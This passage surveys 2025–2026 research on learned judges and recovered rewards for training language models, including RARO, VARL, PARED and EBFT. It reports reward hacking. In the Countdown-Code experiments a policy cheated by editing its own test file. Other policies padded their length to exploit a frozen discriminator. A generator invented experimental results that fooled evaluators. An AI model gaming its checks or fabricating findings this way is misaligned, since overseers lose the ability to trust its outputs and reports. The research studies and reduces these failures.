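Cai and colleagues tried to replace the exact check used in reasoning training. Their system, RARO, uses one language model both to generate answers and to judge them. The judge sees a reference answer and a generated one side by side, reasons about them, and either picks the one it thinks is the reference or declares a tie. It earns 1 point for a correct pick and, on the mathematics tasks, 0.55 for a tie, so on those tasks it should declare a tie unless it is more than 55% sure which answer is the reference.

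They tested RARO on Countdown, where the model must combine four integers to make 24, and on DeepMath, a broad set of mathematics problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Task and model size | Supervised fine-tuning | RARO | Exact check as reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Countdown, 1.5B | 40.7 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
| DeepMath, 1.5B | 35.7 | 41.3 | 50.9 |
| DeepMath, 3B | 39.0 | 49.1 | 55.8 |
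| DeepMath, 7B | 42.3 | 57.5 | 66.2 |

In every comparison, RARO scored higher than fine-tuning but lower than the exact check. It trailed the exact check by about 3 points on Countdown, where anyone can check a solution by doing the arithmetic, and by 7 to 10 points on DeepMath, where checking may require solving the problem. This fits the idea that a learned judge helps most when judging an answer is easier than writing one, though two tasks are not much evidence.

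Accuracy depended heavily on the judge's design. When the judge could not reason before its verdict, it declared a tie every time, and accuracy on the smallest DeepMath model fell from 41.3% to 35.9%. Accuracy fell to 35.4% when the judge did not keep training on a store of old answers. In that run, the generator seems to have cycled through tricks that the judge could no longer detect. RARO also trained models to write poems, which have no exact check. GPT-5 preferred the 7B model's poem to the human original in 25.0% of comparisons, against 5.9% when the model was trained by fine-tuning instead. However, the rewards oscillated during RARO training.

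Two other systems score the steps of the reasoning. One is R-AIRL, by Fanconi and colleagues (2025), which needs demonstrations that include the expert's reasoning. According to Bou and colleagues, it learns by contrasting this reasoning with artificially corrupted copies.

*rePIRL* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) stays much closer to the original method. It gives every token a reward, estimates the partition function by importance sampling, as in guided cost learning, and adds an entropy bonus for the policy. The demonstrations are worked solutions by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, four for each of 7,000 mathematics and 7,000 programming problems. In the main runs, the learned reward is a small addition to an exact check. A 4-billion-parameter model trained with both averaged 41.6% on five mathematics benchmarks and 39.8% on two programming benchmarks, compared with 38.4% and 35.5% when trained with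 the exact check alone.

Wu and colleagues also froze the finished reward and used it, without an exact check, to train a new policy on a different set of mathematics problems. The new policy did about as well as one trained with the check, so the learned reward remained useful after its own training. But the reward had already learned which solutions were right from an exact check, as well as from demonstrations. To keep training stable, Wu and colleagues had counted the policy's correct solutions as expert examples and only its failures as the policy's own.

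### Multiplying the judge by a check

Damani and colleagues combine the two signals directly in a system called VARL:

$$R = \mathbf{1}[\text{the answer passes the check}] \times D,$$

where $D$ is the judge's probability that the answer is a reference. A wrong answer earns nothing however human it looks. The form of the reward matters here. Finn and colleagues had rewarded the policy with $\log D - \log(1-D)$, which averages below zero until the distributions match. Multiplied by a check, it would make correct answers worse on average than wrong ones, which score zero.

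In one experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model repaired faulty Python programs. Training on the tests alone taught it to rewrite programs from scratch, despite instructions not to. VARL raised the share of correct repairs from 50% to 65%, about the same gain as training on the tests alone, and kept the edits about as small as human ones.

In another, Countdown-Code, the model could cheat by editing the file that tested its answer. When trained on the test result alone, it cheated in more than 96% of answers, even with a KL penalty towards the fine-tuned model. With VARL it cheated in 1%, and true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%. Cheating appeared briefly around step 30, then fell, probably because the judge learned to recognize it as the generator's work. The judge could do this because only 10% of the demonstrations contained cheating.

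### Reference answers as the only reward

Bou and colleagues removed the check altogether and made the judge a separate model that can be much larger than the generator. For a question $x$, reasoning $z$ and answer $y$, the reward is

$$r(x,z,y) = \mathbf{1}[\text{valid format}] \times D(x,y).$$

The judge receives the question and one answer, without the reasoning. It outputs a single token, A for a reference answer or B for a generated one, and $D$ is the probability it assigns to A. Answers in the wrong format score zero and are not sent to the judge.

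A judge that becomes too accurate too early scores every generated answer near zero, which gives the generator little to learn from. Bou and colleagues therefore skip updates to the judge, after a warm-up, whenever a running average of its accuracy is above a threshold (90% for multiplication and 75% for the other tasks). They limit consecutive skips to 20 or 50 so that the judge is eventually trained on the generator's recent answers.

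Three of the tasks have exact answers, which the researchers used only for evaluation. One was to multiply two four-digit numbers, and another was a version of Countdown-Code. In the third, the model was given a molecule in SMILES notation and had to give its formula. Ethanol, for example, is CCO in SMILES, and its formula is C₂H₆O. All the models belong to the Qwen3 family.

| Training method | Multiplication | Countdown-Code | Chemistry |
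| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Generator size | 0.6B | 1.7B | 8B |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.5% | 44.9% | 94.5% |
| Exact check | 93.8% | 85.8% | 67.9% |
| Exact check times a judge of the generator's size | 92.5% | 85.4% | 77.6% |
| Judge of the generator's size | 86.1% | 71.8% | 77.3% |
| Larger judge | 94.9% (4B) | 87.8% (32B) | 81.6% (32B) |

The Countdown-Code figures are average rewards. A well-formed wrong answer earns 0.2 there, so the pass rates are lower.

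On multiplication and Countdown-Code, the larger judges matched the exact check. Their small leads over it are within the margin of error, and Bou and colleagues trained the judge-only runs for longer. Judge size clearly mattered on Countdown-Code, where the smaller judges stalled or got worse and the 32B judge needed about 4,000 steps to overtake the check.

In chemistry, the 32B judge clearly beat the exact check. Bou and colleagues suggest this is because GRPO learns from differences between answers to the same question. If all eight answers are wrong, an exact check gives them the same reward and the generator learns nothing, but a judge can still score the nearly right ones higher. This cannot be the whole explanation, because multiplying the check by the judge's score also gives eight wrong answers zero, yet that reward reached 77.6%.

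The comparison with fine-tuning is uneven because the reference answers contain no reasoning. The fine-tuned model had to write an eight-digit product straight away, while the other models could work it out first. In chemistry, where this mattered less, fine-tuning, the simplest method, was also the best by 13 points.

### Style, origin and quality

The judge's labels record only whether an answer came from the references or the generator. If the references are always right and the generator is sometimes wrong, correctness helps to predict the origin, but so may length, formatting or word choice. The judge's loss does not favour correctness over these other features. Bou and colleagues argue that this problem goes away with capable models, because once the generator has copied the references' length and formatting, the judge has to rely on deeper differences.

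The three tasks with exact answers support this, up to a point. A wrong product looks just like a right one, so a judge that cannot rely on style has to learn something about multiplication. It could reject an answer to 4,321 × 5,678 that does not end in 8 or is far too small without multiplying exactly. The scores tracked how close an answer was to the truth, more so with larger judges, and they still did when the judge's overall accuracy had fallen almost to 50%.

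But these tasks were designed to leave little room for style. The researchers also told the judge what to look for. The multiplication prompt describes the references as exact products, and the Countdown-Code prompt lists the rules for a valid solution. The judge had to work out how to apply these criteria, but it did not have to discover them from the examples.

Damani and colleagues found the opposite when they trained with the judge alone. On program repair, the generator learned to make small edits, as human programmers do, but its accuracy did not improve. Checking whether an edit works requires understanding the program, which is harder than checking whether the edit is small.

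On Damani and colleagues' version of Countdown-Code, too, the judge alone barely improved accuracy, although Bou and colleagues succeeded on nearly the same task. Judge size cannot fully explain the difference, since Bou and colleagues' generator did much better than fine-tuning even with a 1.7B judge. Bou and colleagues' judge saw only the arithmetic expression and a note on whether the test file had changed, while Damani and colleagues' judge read both files in full. Damani and colleagues also trained for fewer than 120 steps (one pass through 15,000 examples in batches of 128), while Bou and colleagues trained for thousands. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time.

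Surface features become a problem with longer texts. When Damani and colleagues trained a judge on whole short stories, it relied heavily on length, and the length of the generated stories fluctuated widely. They got better results by having another language model summarize each story's plot, style and tone, and showing the judge only the summary. However, this method requires someone to decide which features belong in the summary.

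Ordinary fine-tuning can also copy surface features. Ye and colleagues found that it reproduced more of the teacher's short word sequences than GAD did but scored lower on quality.

Bou and colleagues tested open-ended writing by asking an 8B generator for a plausible research abstract, without naming a field. All the reference abstracts were biomedical. When trained against a 14B judge that kept learning, the generator moved almost entirely to biomedical topics, and its abstracts stayed about as varied as before. For comparison, they also trained against a fixed judge, Claude Haiku 4.5. This judge was given a real abstract beside each generated one, and its prompt named the field. The reward from the fixed judge kept rising, but 125 of the last 128 abstracts were about microplastics in Pacific oysters. The two judges also differed in other ways, but one would expect this narrowing from maximizing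 a fixed score.

In the largest experiment, a 32-billion-parameter generator wrote an abstract for each of a set of grant titles from the US National Institutes of Health, and Qwen3-235B was the judge. To steady training, the researchers showed the judge old abstracts as well as new ones and computed rewards with a slowly updated copy of it. Evaluators then saw a real and a generated abstract for the same title and had to pick the generated one. The table shows how often they picked wrongly; guessing would give 50%.

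| Writer of the abstract | Five language models | People with or studying for a biomedical PhD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | 27% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1% | 37% |
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | at most 4% | 44% |
| Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned on real abstracts | 4% | n/a |
| Qwen3-32B, trained against the judge | 35% | 55% |

After the model was trained, people could not tell the abstracts apart, and language models often could not either. But the table measures resemblance rather than quality. Even before training, the 32B model deceived people more often than three much stronger commercial models did, which would be strange if evaluators were rewarding good science.

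Bou and colleagues observed that later abstracts argue more coherently, with hypotheses that follow from preliminary findings and experiments that address other explanations. The generator had only a title to work from, so it invented the findings. One abstract, which deceived all five language models and most of the people, reports that a new treatment for kidney injury worked better in mice than the leading drug candidate. Real grant abstracts contain such results, so the judge rewards including them, but it cannot check whether anyone did the experiment. As a next step, Bou and colleagues propose giving both models real results.

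A judge that scores whether an answer came from the references also limits how good the model's answers can get, unlike an exact check. An ideal judge can easily distinguish an answer better than any reference from the references, so it gives that answer a low score. VARL has a milder form of this problem, since a correct and elegant rewrite of a faulty program gets a lower reward than a correct small patch.

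### Size and cost

Most of these experiments are small by the standards of 2026, and the reports of cost are hard to compare.

| System | Largest generator | Largest judge | Reported scale or cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GAD | 14B | 14B | About 2,400 steps of 256 prompts |
| RARO | 7B | Same network as the generator | 32 H100 GPUs for the 7B model; steps took 15% to 32% longer than with an exact check |
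| rePIRL | 4B | 4B | 13.3 hours on eight GPUs for a 3B model, against 9 with an exact check alone |
| VARL | 8B | 8B | One pass through 15,000 to 25,000 examples |
| Bou and colleagues | 32B | 235B | 1,024 generated abstracts per step in the grant experiment |

A learned judge can add training steps as well as time per step, because it has to learn before its rewards are useful to the generator. RARO needed more steps than training with an exact check to reach similar accuracy on Countdown. Bou and colleagues give no total in GPU-hours, but at 1,024 abstracts per step, their judge had scored about 2 million by step 2,000. Developers can discard the judge after training, so running the generator takes no extra compute.

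The research comes from universities and from companies including Microsoft, Together AI and Edison Scientific. rePIRL also has co-authors at Meta AI and Google DeepMind. All of these systems train open Qwen or Llama models. None of the papers reports that a leading laboratory trains its own products this way.

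## Matching features of whole responses

Abbeel and Ng matched the average features of demonstrated trips, and Ziebart and colleagues kept that requirement when they added maximum entropy. Most language-model judges have no such list of features. They take in raw text and can use any difference they find in it. Two methods from 2026 return to features the developer fixes in advance. One uses eight properties of a complete response, and the other uses thousands of activations, the intermediate numbers a neural network computes as it processes text. *Adversarial Feature Matching for Text Generation* (2017) describes an earlier system that matched features of whole sentences, but its features kept changing during training to focus on the differences that were hardest to remove.

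### Eight features and a logistic regression

Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, wanted one model to answer the same prompt differently for adults and for children. They took 2,000 prompts from a public Anthropic dataset and had GPT-5.1 answer each one twice, once with instructions for adults and once with instructions for children. These 4,000 answers are the demonstrations, so the expert is a language model, although the title refers to humans.

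Their method, Projected Alignment Reward Estimated from Demonstrations (PARED), reduces each response to eight numbers:

- scores from 1 to 10 for helpfulness and harmlessness, which another language model, Gemma 3 27B, assigns
- the shares of five topics, which a statistical method derives from the words in the responses
- the length in tokens, divided by 2,048

A logistic regression then estimates the probability that a response came from an expert:

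$$D = \sigma(w\cdot u + b).$$

Here the 44 entries of $u$ are the eight features, their squares and the product of every pair. Each audience has its own discriminator, and both discriminators train one shared policy. The reward for a response is $\log D$, with a small KL penalty.

The squares let the discriminator detect a wrong spread as well as a wrong average. Suppose the experts write 200 tokens in half their responses and 800 in the other half. A policy that always writes 500 tokens has the right average length, but its average squared length is 250,000 instead of 340,000.

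The link to the older methods is close. When $w$ and $b$ are zero, the discriminator gives every response a probability of 50%, and the gradient of its objective with respect to $w$ is

$$\tfrac12\big(\mathbb{E}_E[u] - \mathbb{E}_\pi[u]\big).$$

This is half the 2008 gradient, which is the demonstrated feature averages minus the expected ones. Because the objective is concave, the discriminator can do no better than guessing if and only if all 44 averages match.

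As the policy changes, the program refits the discriminator before scoring each new batch. The fit gives half the weight to the original data and half to policy responses from the last 30 steps and the demonstrations for the same prompts.

### Choosing answers and training on the reward

Wiliński and colleagues first used the reward to choose among finished answers. They fitted discriminators to separate the demonstrations from answers by GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model. On held-out data, the discriminators scored a random demonstration higher than a random GPT-OSS answer 83% of the time for adults and 91% for children (AUCs of 0.83 and 0.91, where guessing gives 0.5).

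GPT-OSS then wrote 16 answers to each test prompt, and a judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared the highest-scoring one with another picked at random. The highest-scoring answer won 58.2% of the comparisons that were not ties. Wiliński and colleagues suggest that the gain was modest because the 16 answers were too alike. A control experiment points to another reason. When GPT-5.1 wrote both sets of answers, one under the expert instructions and one under neutral instructions, the AUC was only 0.676. Much of the original separation therefore probably came from recognizing which model wrote an answer, which does not help in choosing among answers from one model.

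Training on the reward worked better. The table shows how often the judge preferred each trained model to the model it started from, excluding ties. The "evaluator's scores" rows use the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores as the reward, with no discriminator.

| Training | Qwen2.5 3B | Gemma 3 4B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | 79.0% | 50.1% |
| Evaluator's scores, no SFT | 72.4% | 68.4% |
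| PARED, no SFT | 72.1% | 51.7% |
| SFT, then evaluator's scores | 73.8% | 75.9% |
| SFT, then DPO | 82.0% | 54.2% |
| SFT, then PARED | 85.8% | 61.8% |

On Qwen, fine-tuning followed by PARED did best, with 599 wins, 99 losses and 102 ties against the starting model. Its lead over DPO is less certain, because the two methods were not compared directly, their 95% intervals overlap, and those intervals do not cover variation between training runs. The comparison with maximizing the evaluator's scores is more informative. Maximizing them made the fine-tuned model worse, while PARED, which uses the same scores as features, made it better. The discriminator evidently learned something useful about how the demonstrations combine the features.

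Gemma shows the opposite pattern: maximizing the evaluator's scores alone beat PARED by 14 points. Fine-tuning on the demonstrations had not changed Gemma's performance. By this judge's standards, the demonstrations may have been no better than what Gemma already wrote. If so, rewarding Gemma for resembling them would help little.

PARED also helped with less data and on another dataset. With 500 demonstrations, Qwen's win rate rose from 57.9% after fine-tuning to 65.5% with PARED added. On UltraFeedback, a set of general prompts for which DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the demonstrations, the win rate rose from 56.1% to 66.6%, and PARED without fine-tuning reached 71.7%.

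It is less clear that matching features explains the gains. When training started from the original Qwen model, a measure of the distance between the policy's features and the experts' fell by 69%. When it started from the fine-tuned model, which gave the best win rate, the distance tripled, from 0.0075 to 0.0236, even though the policy won more often. Wiliński and colleagues acknowledge that a single judge measured quality and that part of the gain may reflect that judge's bias toward certain styles or lengths.

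### Longer and longer answers

Refitting the discriminator mattered most when training started from the fine-tuned model. Wiliński and colleagues repeated that run with a discriminator that was fitted once at the start and then frozen. The demonstrations averaged 532 tokens, but the policy's responses grew from an average of 574 tokens over the first 50 steps to 1,480 over the last 50. By then the discriminator's AUC had fallen to 0.076, which means that it scored a random policy response above a random expert response about 92% of the time. But judged by Gemini, the policy's win rate over the original model was only 58.1%, far below the fine-tuned model's 79.0%.

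With only 44 coefficients per audience, the cause is easy to look up. For adults, the coefficient is +2.57 on length and +2.75 on squared length. The product of length and helpfulness has −1.78, and the product of length and harmlessness has +2.68. Take a response with scores of 8 for helpfulness and 9 for harmlessness, and ignore the topics. If it grows from 574 to 1,480 tokens with the same scores, the log-odds change by

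$$1.13 + 1.22 - 0.63 + 1.07 = 2.79 .$$

That is enough to raise $D$ from 50% to 94%, and the KL penalty was too weak to stop the policy from exploiting it.

The discriminator had little to learn from in this run because the fine-tuned policy already resembled the experts. At the start of the matching run with refitting, the AUC was 0.522, barely better than guessing. When training started from the original Qwen model, where the initial AUC was 0.831, a frozen discriminator caused no such growth in length.

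But even a perfect discriminator can fail in this way if it stays frozen. Suppose expert responses average 600 tokens and the policy's average 400, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 150. The exact log-odds that a response of $x$ tokens came from an expert are then

$$\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)} = \frac{200\,(x-500)}{150^2},$$

which is 0.9 at 600 tokens and 8.9 at 1,500. Experts almost never write 1,500 tokens, but this policy is even less likely to, so the discriminator is right to attribute such a response to an expert. Used as a fixed reward, though, the same formula keeps pushing the policy to write more after it has passed 600 tokens. The reward describes how one policy differed from the experts. Once the policy has corrected that difference, the reward is out of date.

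Reward models trained on human comparisons have a related problem. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that if a reward model cannot represent human preferences exactly, the parameters that best fit the fine-tuned model's responses are generally not the best for a later policy's responses, even with unlimited data from the fine-tuned model. They correct for this by giving more weight to old comparisons whose responses the current policy is likely to write. Wolf and Kirk (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied the more expensive remedy of collecting new feedback and retraining. Over-optimization tended to decrease from round to round, but so did the gains in performance. PARED can refit at every step because its labels record only who wrote each response, so it needs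 no new judgements.

With refitting, average length rose only from 553 to 648 tokens, and the AUC stayed near 0.54. This is the model with the 85.8% win rate, and it beat the frozen-discriminator model in 84.2% of decided comparisons.

Deleting the length feature worked about as well. Without it, the fine-tuned model reached 83.7% with a frozen discriminator and 84.6% with refitting. Starting from the original Qwen model, PARED with refitting reached 84.6% without the length feature and 72.1% with it. These figures come from separate rounds of judging, but a baseline included in both scored almost the same each time. Refitting fixed the shortcut, but the length feature may not have been worth including.

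### Matching a frozen model's activations

Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026), in *Matching Features, Not Tokens*, need neither a discriminator nor hand-chosen features. Their method, energy-based fine-tuning (EBFT), has the model continue a passage $c$ from a real text and compares its continuations $\hat y$ with the real one, $y$. A frozen copy of the original model reads them all. The features $\phi$ are this copy's activations at a quarter, half and three quarters of its depth. The loss is the squared distance between the average features:

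$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_c\Big\|\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat y\sim\pi}[\phi(c,\hat y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y}[\phi(c,y)]\,\Big\|^2 .$$

Abbeel and Ng compared averages over whole tasks, while EBFT compares them separately for each passage. The model writes four continuations, and each one earns

$$r(\hat y) = 2\,\phi(\hat y)\cdot\big(\phi(y) - \bar\phi_{\text{others}}\big),$$

where $\bar\phi_{\text{others}}$ is the average over the other three. A continuation gains by resembling the real text and loses by resembling the model's other attempts. On average, this is a reward with linear weights, and the weights are twice the gap between demonstrated and expected features.

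In the earlier example, the references use two wordings equally often, while the generator uses the first 90% of the time and the second 10%. If the features record only which wording appears, the average rewards are 2 × (0.5 − 0.9) = −0.8 for the first wording and +0.8 for the second. Both are zero when the generator also uses the wordings equally often. The program calculates the weights from the model's current output, so they do not go out of date as a frozen discriminator does.

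The term that penalizes resemblance to other attempts is essential to matching the distribution. When Jelassi and colleagues trained without the ordinary next-token loss and halved or removed this term, the model became steadily worse at predicting real text.

They also prove that with a KL penalty added to the loss, the best policy is again an exponential tilt of the reference model. The reward in the exponent is a weighted sum of features, with weights that maximize the likelihood of the data subject to a limit on their size. This is the 2008 model with a reference model and regularization added. The equivalence explains the method's name, but it doesn't directly apply to their experiments, which used no KL penalty.

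The continuations are only eight tokens long for code and four for translation, so during training EBFT matches many small pieces of a response and never a complete one. Even so, the features also matched better on much longer continuations.

The main experiments used models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. In the table, the reward for reinforcement learning is whether a program passes its tests or, for translation, the BLEU score. COMET is a learned measure of translation quality.

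| Measure | SFT | Reinforcement learning | EBFT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Programming questions, most likely answer correct | 48.3% | 53.5% | 54.8% |
| Programming questions, at least one of 16 correct | 72.8% | 75.2% | 77.1% |
| Python questions only, after training on raw code, most likely answer correct | 50.4% | n/a | 54.8% |
| Translation, COMET | 0.717 | 0.697 | 0.725 |
| Next-token loss on programming data (lower is better) | 0.289 | 0.774 | 0.207 |

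The table shows the best results for each method across several settings. EBFT roughly matched reinforcement learning on programming without running any tests. When both methods began from a fine-tuned model, reinforcement learning scored 52.9% on single sampled answers, slightly better than EBFT's 50.8%. The third row matters most in practice, because raw code comes without tests, so this kind of reinforcement learning cannot use it.

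The last row is more surprising because EBFT reached a lower next-token loss than fine-tuning, which minimizes that loss directly. The EBFT objective usually included a small next-token term, but EBFT beat fine-tuning even without that term. On raw code, the two methods had about the same loss. Reinforcement learning's loss was high partly because the setup had no KL penalty to keep the model close to ordinary text.

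One epoch of EBFT on the programming data took about 36 hours, compared with half an hour for fine-tuning on a single GPU, although Jelassi and colleagues say their code is not yet well optimized. In a Microsoft talk, *New fine-tuning of language models*, Lara and Domingo-Enrich report that the company already uses EBFT internally.

### Inspectable and high-dimensional features

A change to a response affects PARED's reward only if it changes at least one of the eight numbers. If a medical answer gives the wrong dose, only Gemma's two scores can reflect the mistake, and if they don't, the reward won't either. An answer that gets an 8 for helpfulness through flattery counts the same as one that deserves it. Refitting can stop the policy from scoring higher than the experts, but it can't stop the policy from matching their scores with worse answers.

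The reward that Wiliński and colleagues call inspectable is only partly so. The coefficients show how much helpfulness counts, but not why Gemma gave a particular response an 8, and the five topics have no names. Length is the only feature that anyone can check directly, and the exploit the researchers found involved length. A policy that exploited Gemma's scores would be harder to detect.

EBFT uses thousands of activations, which can capture differences in wording or code structure that nobody thought to list. But the activations don't show why a continuation scored well, so people could only detect a shortcut by reading the text. The model cannot pad its continuations during training because they are all eight tokens long, but that is too short to reveal that a program fails on its last line.

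It is also unclear how much the features' content matters. Replacing the frozen copy's weights with random numbers hurt EBFT only modestly, and computing the features with a 7-billion-parameter model worked no better than with the 1.5-billion-parameter one. Rescaling the features so that a few correlated ones did not dominate mattered more.

Damani and colleagues object that EBFT matches a fixed set of statistics, whereas a judge that keeps training can learn to detect differences nobody specified. Their own judge, when given whole stories, learned to detect differences in length. Jelassi and colleagues suggest learned or adaptive features for future work. These would let EBFT detect new differences too, but its reward would then depend on a second model that changes during training.

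## Comparing recovered rewards with known ones

Many different rewards can usually explain the same behaviour, so the obvious way to check a recovered reward is to start with a known one. A researcher trains a language model on the known reward, recovers a reward from the text the model writes, and compares the two. Wulfmeier and colleagues could compare their recovered rewards only with measures of quality such as ROUGE, but several other studies since 2024 have had the true reward to compare against.

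A recovered reward can face three different tests:

- Prediction: can it tell what the observed model will do, for instance which of two texts that model wrote?
- Ranking: does it put new outputs in the same order as the true reward?
- Optimisation: does a model trained on it behave well by the standard of the true reward?

Suppose the true reward penalises insults, and a model trained on it stops insulting people but also writes shorter answers. A recovered reward that favours short answers would be good at predicting which of two answers came from the trained model, because it is usually the shorter one. It would be worse at ranking answers by the true reward, since some long answers are polite and some short ones are rude. A model trained on this recovered reward would eventually produce empty answers.

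### A known toxicity reward

Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, used a toxicity classifier as the known reward. They trained Pythia models with 70 million and 410 million parameters to write less toxic text, then recovered a reward with a maximum-margin method. The recovered reward is a linear function of the model's internal representation of a text. The loss falls by one point for every point by which a non-toxic text outscores a toxic one, and rises by two for every point by which it falls short, so ranking a pair the wrong way round has double weight. (In the main experiments the multiplier was 5 or 10.)

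Joselowitz and colleagues report that the recovered rewards classified 84% of test comments correctly for the smaller model and 89% for the larger, but the error rates in their appendix imply accuracies of about 75% and 85%. The smaller model's reward missed half of the toxic comments but rarely flagged a harmless one. The larger model's reward caught 95% of the toxic comments and wrongly flagged 26% of the harmless ones.

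"Correctly" here means in agreement with human labels. The larger model's recovered reward agreed with the true reward on only 72% of the comments. The appendix figures imply that the true reward was right about 83% of the time, so the two rewards were almost equally accurate but made mistakes on different comments. One likely reason is that the main experiment seems to have used human-labelled comments instead of a perfectly trained model's output, so the recovered reward would have learned to match the human labels rather than the true reward.

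The paper also found that eight of the 60 rewards recovered for the smaller model classified comments about equally well but gave them very different scores. Some gave harmless text a high reward, while others gave toxic text a large penalty. Joselowitz and colleagues take this as a sign that behaviour does not determine the reward. But some of the variation reflects when training stopped, because the 60 rewards are successive stages of one training run and the loss above keeps falling as the scores move apart.

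They then trained new models on the recovered rewards. The table gives each model's probability of toxic output on a standard set of prompts. For the models trained with reinforcement learning, this is an average over 15 random seeds.

| Reward used for training | 70M model | 410M model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (supervised fine-tuning only) | 12.4% | 23.7% |
| True reward | 6.7% | 22.2% |
| Recovered reward | 6.2% | 22.3% |
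| Reward recovered after a failed training run | 16.5% | 23.6% |

The smaller model's reward passes the optimisation test. The larger model's result is not very informative, because even training on the true reward lowered toxicity by only 1.5 points. The last row comes from cases in which the original training had barely changed the model, so there was almost no difference in behaviour to learn from. The method still returned a reward, but for the smaller model that reward classified every comment as non-toxic, and training on it increased toxicity.

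### Better prediction, greater distance

Some of the same researchers later measured how far recovered rewards lie from the true one. In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) collected 20,000 pairs of texts, each with one text from a model before toxicity training and one from after. With only two texts to choose from, maximum entropy becomes the logistic loss used for human comparisons. They also tried giving extra weight to "failures", which are either pairs that the current reward ranks wrongly or nearly ties, or texts that it misclassifies according to toxicity labels.

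Their distance measure removes differences of scale and starting point between two rewards, then adds up the remaining differences in score. It is 0 for identical rewards and 2 for opposite ones. The AUC measures how well a reward distinguishes the preferred texts in the pairs from the others.

| Method, on Pythia 410M | AUC | Distance from true reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum margin | 0.894 | 0.686 |
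| Maximum entropy | 0.885 | 0.709 |
| Maximum entropy, failures found with labels | 0.909 | 0.628 |
| Maximum entropy, failures found without labels | 0.922 | 0.822 |

The version in the last row separates the texts best, but it is further from the true reward than plain maximum entropy is. The paper's text describes it as the closest, which the paper's table contradicts. Reinforcement learning changes more than a model's toxicity, so a method that concentrates on the hardest pairs may learn differences between the two models that the true reward does not measure. The labels would help prevent this.

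For the optimisation test, Patel and colleagues used a different model with 360 million parameters. About 9% of its outputs were toxic after training on an ordinary recovered reward, compared with 6% for a failure-aware reward and 4% for the true one.

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR^3*, report a much closer recovery with a larger model, Llama-2-7B, which they trained on each of five known reward models. For every prompt, they took one answer from the trained model and four from the starting model. The recovered reward $R$ learns to pick out the trained model's answer, with probability

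$$P(i) = \frac{e^{R(x,y_i)}}{\sum_j e^{R(x,y_j)}} .$$

If the trained model's probabilities are proportional to the starting model's probabilities times $e^{R}$, the partition function cancels, as in DPO, and so do the starting model's probabilities. The remaining sum is over five answers instead of all possible texts.

The recovered rewards agreed with the true ones on 84% to 88% of comparisons between two answers. The rank correlations ranged from 0.81 to 0.89, although the paper's introduction gives 0.89 as the minimum. For one reward model, the correlation rose from 0.79 with 5,000 pairs to 0.89 with 50,000.

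New models trained on the recovered rewards won 46% to 49% of comparisons with the original trained models, where 50% would mean equal quality. Beigi and colleagues also compared other ways to copy the trained model:

| Method | Score under the true reward |
| --- | --- |
| Starting model | 2.15 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the trained model's answers | 3.78 |
| Training on the recovered reward | 4.41 |
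| DPO, with the trained model's answers preferred | 4.52 |
| Original trained model | 4.55 |

DPO did slightly better without a separate reward, so recovering one is unnecessary if the only aim is to copy behaviour. But a separate reward is easier to inspect. Beigi and colleagues split theirs into features and used these to detect answers that exploited a preference for length, with an AUC of 0.88, against 0.79 for a simple rule. Choosing the features required roughly 100 to 500 known examples of the fault. The new training used the same settings as the original, so it did not test the effect of optimising the recovered reward much harder.

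### A distribution over rewards

A single recovered reward gives no indication of how many others would fit. Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, therefore estimate a distribution over reward weights $\theta$. They start from a normal distribution centred on zero and update it with pairs of texts from a trained and an untrained model:

$$p(\theta\mid D) \propto p(\theta)\prod_i \sigma(\alpha\,\theta\cdot\Delta\phi_i).$$

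Here $\Delta\phi_i$ is the difference in features between the two texts in pair $i$, and $\alpha$ is a fixed scale. The data are split into five rounds, and the distribution from each round is the starting point for the next.

The logarithm of the determinant of the distribution's covariance matrix measures how narrow the distribution is, with lower values for narrower distributions. For Llama-3.2-1B, it was −196 after one round and −897 after five. The model represents each text with 2,048 numbers, and the log-determinant adds up the log-variances of all their weights. The drop is therefore about 0.34 per weight, which makes the typical standard deviation only 16% smaller. Accuracy at telling the trained model's text from the other text barely changed, at 76.0% for one round and 75.2% for five.

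The narrowing is also not evidence that the distribution is centred on the right reward. More data usually narrows such a distribution even when the model behind it is wrong. Bou, Patel and colleagues also treat the uncertainty in each weight as independent of the others, which tends to make the result too narrow. (And if the single-round comparison used all the data at once, exact updating would have given the same distribution either way, so the gap would come from the approximation.)

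The optimisation test shows a clearer difference. Training on the average reward from the first round led to reward hacking. The model avoided toxic words by writing fragments unrelated to the prompt, such as "Edit. And". With the rewards from rounds two to five, the text was fluent and toxicity fell about as much as with the true reward. Ranking accuracy had also risen over the rounds, so the first reward may have failed because it was less accurate rather than because its distribution was wider.

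The distribution over rewards is still useful for flagging affected outputs. When the researchers added irrelevant keywords to some prompts, uncertainty about the reward identified the affected outputs with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.88. The AUC was 0.63 to 0.71 for the average reward and close to chance for an ordinary toxicity score.

### When demonstrators share a mistake

In the studies above, the demonstrations came from a model trained on the true reward, or from data used in place of such a model's output. People who write example answers may all be wrong in some way. Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, showed that adding imperfect experts to an optimal one can greatly reduce the set of possible rewards. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, studied the case with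 no optimal expert.

They assume that we know roughly how good each demonstrator is. If demonstrator $k$ falls at most $\epsilon_k$ short of the best possible value, a reward $r$ is consistent with that demonstrator when

$$\max_\pi V_r(\pi) - V_r(\pi_k) \le \epsilon_k .$$

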